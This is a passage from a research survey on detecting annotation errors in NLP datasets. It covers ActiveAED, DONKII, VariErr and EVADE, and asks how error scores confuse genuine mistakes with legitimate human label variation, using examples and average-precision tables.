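The closest follow-up to ActiveAED is *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), which applies error detection to instruction-tuning data, the pairs of instructions and answers that developers use to train chatbots. In one faulty pair, the answer gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4 instead of 6.8. *DONKII* includes three test sets. P3-Donkii has artificial errors, such as empty or swapped answers. SNI-Donkii has real errors that the makers of a large instruction collection corrected during peer review. ADC-Donkii comes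 from Alpaca, a dataset written by an LLM, and has errors that three annotators agreed on after discussion.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared four scorers on four sizes of T5, a family of language models. The best scorer was the average probability the model gives to the words of the answer over all training epochs. With the best model size for each dataset, it reached an average precision of 84.3% on P3-Donkii, where a random ranking scores 50.0%. The margin over random was much smaller on the real errors, with 48.1% against 34.9% on SNI-Donkii and 55.4% against 45.1% on ADC-Donkii. Larger models were not reliably better, and the largest had the lowest average of the four sizes.

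AUM, the score behind ActiveAED, did no better than chance. It averaged between 41.6% and 44.9% over the three datasets, depending on model size, compared with 43.3% for a random ranking. One likely reason is that many different words can continue a sentence correctly, so a high-scoring alternative is often another way of saying the same thing. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked each dataset only once, so they did not test whether corrections would have improved any of these scores.

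## Whether the method can tell errors from legitimate disagreement

Weber and Plank built ActiveAED for data in which every item has one true label. Their experiments use only such data. They exclude the ambiguous tweets from 2014, and their simulated annotator always gives the one listed answer. They leave the interplay between ActiveAED and human label variation to future work.

Plank (2024) took up this question a year later in a May workshop talk, *From Human Label Variation and Model Uncertainty to Error Detection (and Back)?*, where she presented ActiveAED as the third of four case studies. The first introduced human label variation. In the second, on model uncertainty, she argued that a model's confidence should match the spread of human judgments and not just the majority label. The fourth was VariErr, a dataset for separating errors from plausible variation. One of her slides describes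 plausible variation as a continuum, which a method with one true label per item cannot represent.

### A defensible label with a high error score

An item from natural language inference (NLI) shows the problem. The premise includes the words "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is "Tommy hurt his head bringing the picture down". A neutral label means the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. In ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 crowd workers for every item, 72 people chose entailment, 25 neutral and 3 contradiction. Neutral is defensible because "his" may refer to someone other than Tommy.

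Suppose a dataset labels this item neutral and a model gives the three labels the same probabilities as the crowd after every epoch. ActiveAED's score for the neutral label would be 0.72 − 0.25 = +0.47. Contradiction would score 0.72 − 0.03 = +0.69, so the ranking within this item would be sensible. But ActiveAED also ranks items against each other. In the earlier flight-query example, each copy of a plain mistake scored only +0.2, so the annotator would see the defensible neutral label before those mistakes.

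An annotator who has to choose one true label can keep neutral or change it to entailment, but either way the dataset loses a valid label. Changing the label also affects later rounds. If many items contain a similarly unclear pronoun, each change from neutral to entailment makes the retrained models more confident in entailment, which raises the error scores of the remaining neutral labels. Retraining could therefore help to find other instances of a minority reading, just as it helps to find other instances of a mistake. Nobody appears to have tested this.

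Klie and colleagues consider finding ambiguous items very useful, and on that view the Tommy item belongs near the top of the list. Ranking it there only helps if the annotator can act on the ambiguity. ActiveAED would need to give the annotator a third option, keeping both labels, and its models would have to train on items with several labels. The score would also have to change, because it makes a label look more suspicious when another label also fits. If the models instead estimated a separate probability for each label, entailment and neutral could both get high probabilities and neither would look suspicious.

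### How VariErr defines an error

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used annotators' explanations to decide which labels in VariErr are errors. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 NLI items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label and explained each label in one sentence, producing 1,933 explained labels.

At least a month later, each of the same four people read all the explanations for each item, including their own, without knowing who had written them. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgments in total. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call an explanation self-validated if its author approved it in this second round. A label on an item counts as an error if none of its explanations is self-validated. For the Tommy item, contradiction was an error by this definition. The annotator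 who chose it had explained that the sentence was about strong emotion, not injury.

The paper reports that annotators identified their own errors in 188 items, or 37.6%. This figure seems to count every item on which an annotator rejected one of their own explanations. The annotators assigned 878 distinct labels to the 500 items, and 749 of these labels had at least one self-validated explanation. The other 129 are errors under the strict definition, and they can affect at most 25.8% of the items.

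Much of the variation remained after this check, with the average number of different labels per item falling from 1.76 to 1.50. Neither the error rate nor the amount of variation is typical of NLI data, because the items come from a part of ChaosNLI that contains only items that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

### How well automatic methods find these errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used each method to rank the 878 labels. They did not test ActiveAED, and none of the methods they tested used a correction loop. The score they tested that was most similar to ActiveAED's was average confidence, from *Dataset Cartography*.

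The table gives average precision (AP) in percent. For the last column, the researchers first sorted the labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them, fewest first, and used each method only to break ties.

| Method | AP alone | AP as tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 14.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 37.6 |
| Metadata Archaeology (learns from known errors) | 17.7 | 44.2 |
| Average confidence | 22.8 | 50.4 |
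| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| Label counts from 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 49.8 |
| Label counts from the four annotators | 40.8 | – |
| Approvals from the other annotators | 46.5 | 47.8 |

On VariErr, average confidence did about one and a half times as well as chance. In the ActiveAED experiments on CoNLL-2003, it did more than seven times as well as chance. The difference may be partly because the model had only 500 VariErr items to learn from.

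Only about 24 of the 100 labels that average confidence ranked highest were errors. Around half were valid labels on items that have more than one valid label. Judging by the dataset's published totals, such labels also make up roughly half of the whole dataset, so the ranking did little to keep legitimate variation out of the top 100. This is the most direct evidence that the problem in the Tommy example occurs in practice, although it comes from a related score, not ActiveAED itself.

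GPT-4 did better, with 46 errors in its top 100, almost as many as were found using the other annotators' approvals. But it had an advantage, because the researchers showed it the annotators' explanations, while the methods based on training had only the labels.

Label counts do well partly because of how VariErr defines an error. If only one annotator chose a label, it becomes an error when that person rejects their own explanation, but if two chose it, both have to reject theirs. Annotators rejected 11.4% of their own explanations. If they had done so at random, 11.4% of the labels with one explanation would be errors, but only 1.3% of those with two. The definition also inflates the best result in the table, 50.4%, because that ranking starts from the label counts. Even so, adding average confidence raised AP by almost ten points, so it contributed information that the counts lacked. ActiveAED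 could use the same combination only on datasets that keep several annotators' labels for each item.

### Whether a change of mind proves an error

Reading other people's explanations can help an annotator notice a slip, but it can also lead them to give up a reasonable view. In one VariErr item, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars, then rejected that explanation in the second round. Two of the other three annotators approved it. The label is therefore an error by VariErr's definition, although it would be valid by a majority vote of the other annotators.

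Peers rejected every explanation for 236 labels, while the annotators who assigned them rejected only 129. The paper reports that 51.6% of items had peer rejections. A detector loses average precision if it ranks a label rejected only by peers near the top, even though most of the other annotators found that label unconvincing.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed VariErr under two definitions of error, using statistical models that separate the item's influence from the annotator's. When they counted departures from the consensus label as errors, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. Part of this is circular, because they used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. When they counted labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, ambiguity lowered the odds by about a third. Annotators disagreed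 more on ambiguous items but were more likely to stand by their labels.

Under the second definition, annotators differed widely, and differences between items explained almost none of the variation. By the model's estimate, an annotator one standard deviation above the average had about 3.3 times the average odds of rejecting their own label. Whether a label counts as an error in VariErr therefore depends partly on how strict its annotator is.

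Chew and colleagues also modelled who approved whose explanations. The judge mattered slightly more than the item and much more than the explanation's writer. Some pairs of annotators agreed more than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better than a single shared truth. They call this evidence rather than proof, since annotators who share a shortcut or the same training could produce the same pattern. Four annotators are also too few to estimate precisely how much people differ.

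In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar differences between annotators when they sorted the explanations by type of reasoning. The share of neutral labels ranged from 44% for one annotator to nearly 60% for another. One annotator based 44% of their explanations on something the premise did not mention, while another relied on background inferences in 30% of theirs.

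A self-rejected label is therefore best understood as one its annotator no longer defends. The evidence that it is an error is much stronger when other annotators also reject it, as they did for most of the self-rejected entailment and contradiction labels. The evidence is weaker when only the original annotator changed their mind, as in the newspaper example.

### Language models in place of the annotators

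VariErr's two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025, revised 2026) replaced both rounds with language models, using two sizes each of the openly available Llama and Qwen models. A model first writes every distinct explanation it can find for each possible label. It then scores each explanation from 0 to 1, and a label counts as an error if all its explanations score below a threshold.

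The second step is essential because the models explained nearly every label. Three of the four explained all three labels on every item, whereas the human annotators had explained 1.76 on average. Before validation, only about half of the models' labels matched those that VariErr's annotators had validated. Raising the threshold generally increased that share for the larger models but also discarded more valid labels. The researchers chose their thresholds by comparing the results with ChaosNLI and VariErr, so the experiments still depended on human judgments.

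The best version detected errors with an AP of 26.8%. It used the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was given the explanations from all four models while scoring. None of the other eleven versions beat the 22.8% AP of average confidence.

Zuo, Plank and Peng also tested whether removing detected errors improves training data. They trained two small classifiers on different versions of the VariErr labels and compared the classifiers' predictions with the crowd's labels on other ChaosNLI items. The table shows the results for one classifier, RoBERTa, using the best Llama version. F1 measures how well the classifier predicts labels, and divergence measures how far its probabilities are from the crowd's distribution, so lower divergence is better.

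| Training labels | F1 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, unfiltered | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Human labels without self-rejected ones | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| Human labels without those Llama rejected | 0.676 | 0.181 |
| Llama's labels before validation | 0.331 | 0.119 |
| Llama's labels after validation | 0.635 | 0.082 |

Removing the errors that people had identified made both F1 and divergence worse. Removing the ones that Llama identified improved F1, but divergence was still slightly higher than with unfiltered labels. These results do not show that Llama is better than people at finding errors. Nobody validated the crowd's labels, so they contain mistakes too, and a classifier can match them better by reproducing some of those mistakes.

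A classifier can also lower its divergence by hedging. Before validation, Llama's labels include all three options for every item, so the classifier learns to treat the options as equally likely. Training on these uninformative labels still produced a lower divergence than training on the human labels. The further drop from 0.119 to 0.082 after validation is better evidence that validation helps, especially as F1 nearly doubled.

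GPT-4 and the models in *EVADE* are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores don't show the limit of what language models can do. No newer model appears to have a published result on VariErr's ranking task. In September 2025, a VariErr co-author still named GPT-4 as the best model in slides for the Lamarr Institute (2025). *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses VariErr not for ranking but to generate explanations like those individual annotators would write.

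Research on related tasks gives reasons for caution. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026) reports that groups of models can match the human distribution of NLI labels, but that their patterns of disagreement differ from those of humans and their explanations vary less. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The spread of a model's answers correlated only weakly with the spread of human labels (0.23 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5). A much smaller model trained on human labels reached 0.47. The study covered only small models, so stronger models may do better.

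### Preference data for chatbots

The assumption of one true label is easier to defend when a city has been tagged as a person than when people choose between two chatbot answers. In their position paper, Xu and colleagues argue that variation in such post-training data is worth preserving as a record of the range of human values, whether or not it improves a model. In one of their examples, about whether a language model would need a body to be sentient, one annotator prefers the answer that says no and another prefers the one that treats the question as open. Xu and colleagues want developers to recruit annotators who reflect the target population and to publish each person's labels instead of a single merged label. They accept that some uses require one decision, and suggest recording dissent alongside it, as courts do.

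Most disagreements in the preference datasets that Xu and colleagues discuss are not pure errors, so overwriting the minority label in every conflict would mostly remove legitimate views. Label cleaning should therefore keep a minority preference unless there is a specific reason to think it was a mistake. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' explanations help separate errors from legitimate views, but that doing so reliably remains difficult. Keeping the original labels next to any corrections would at least let later researchers reverse a wrong decision.
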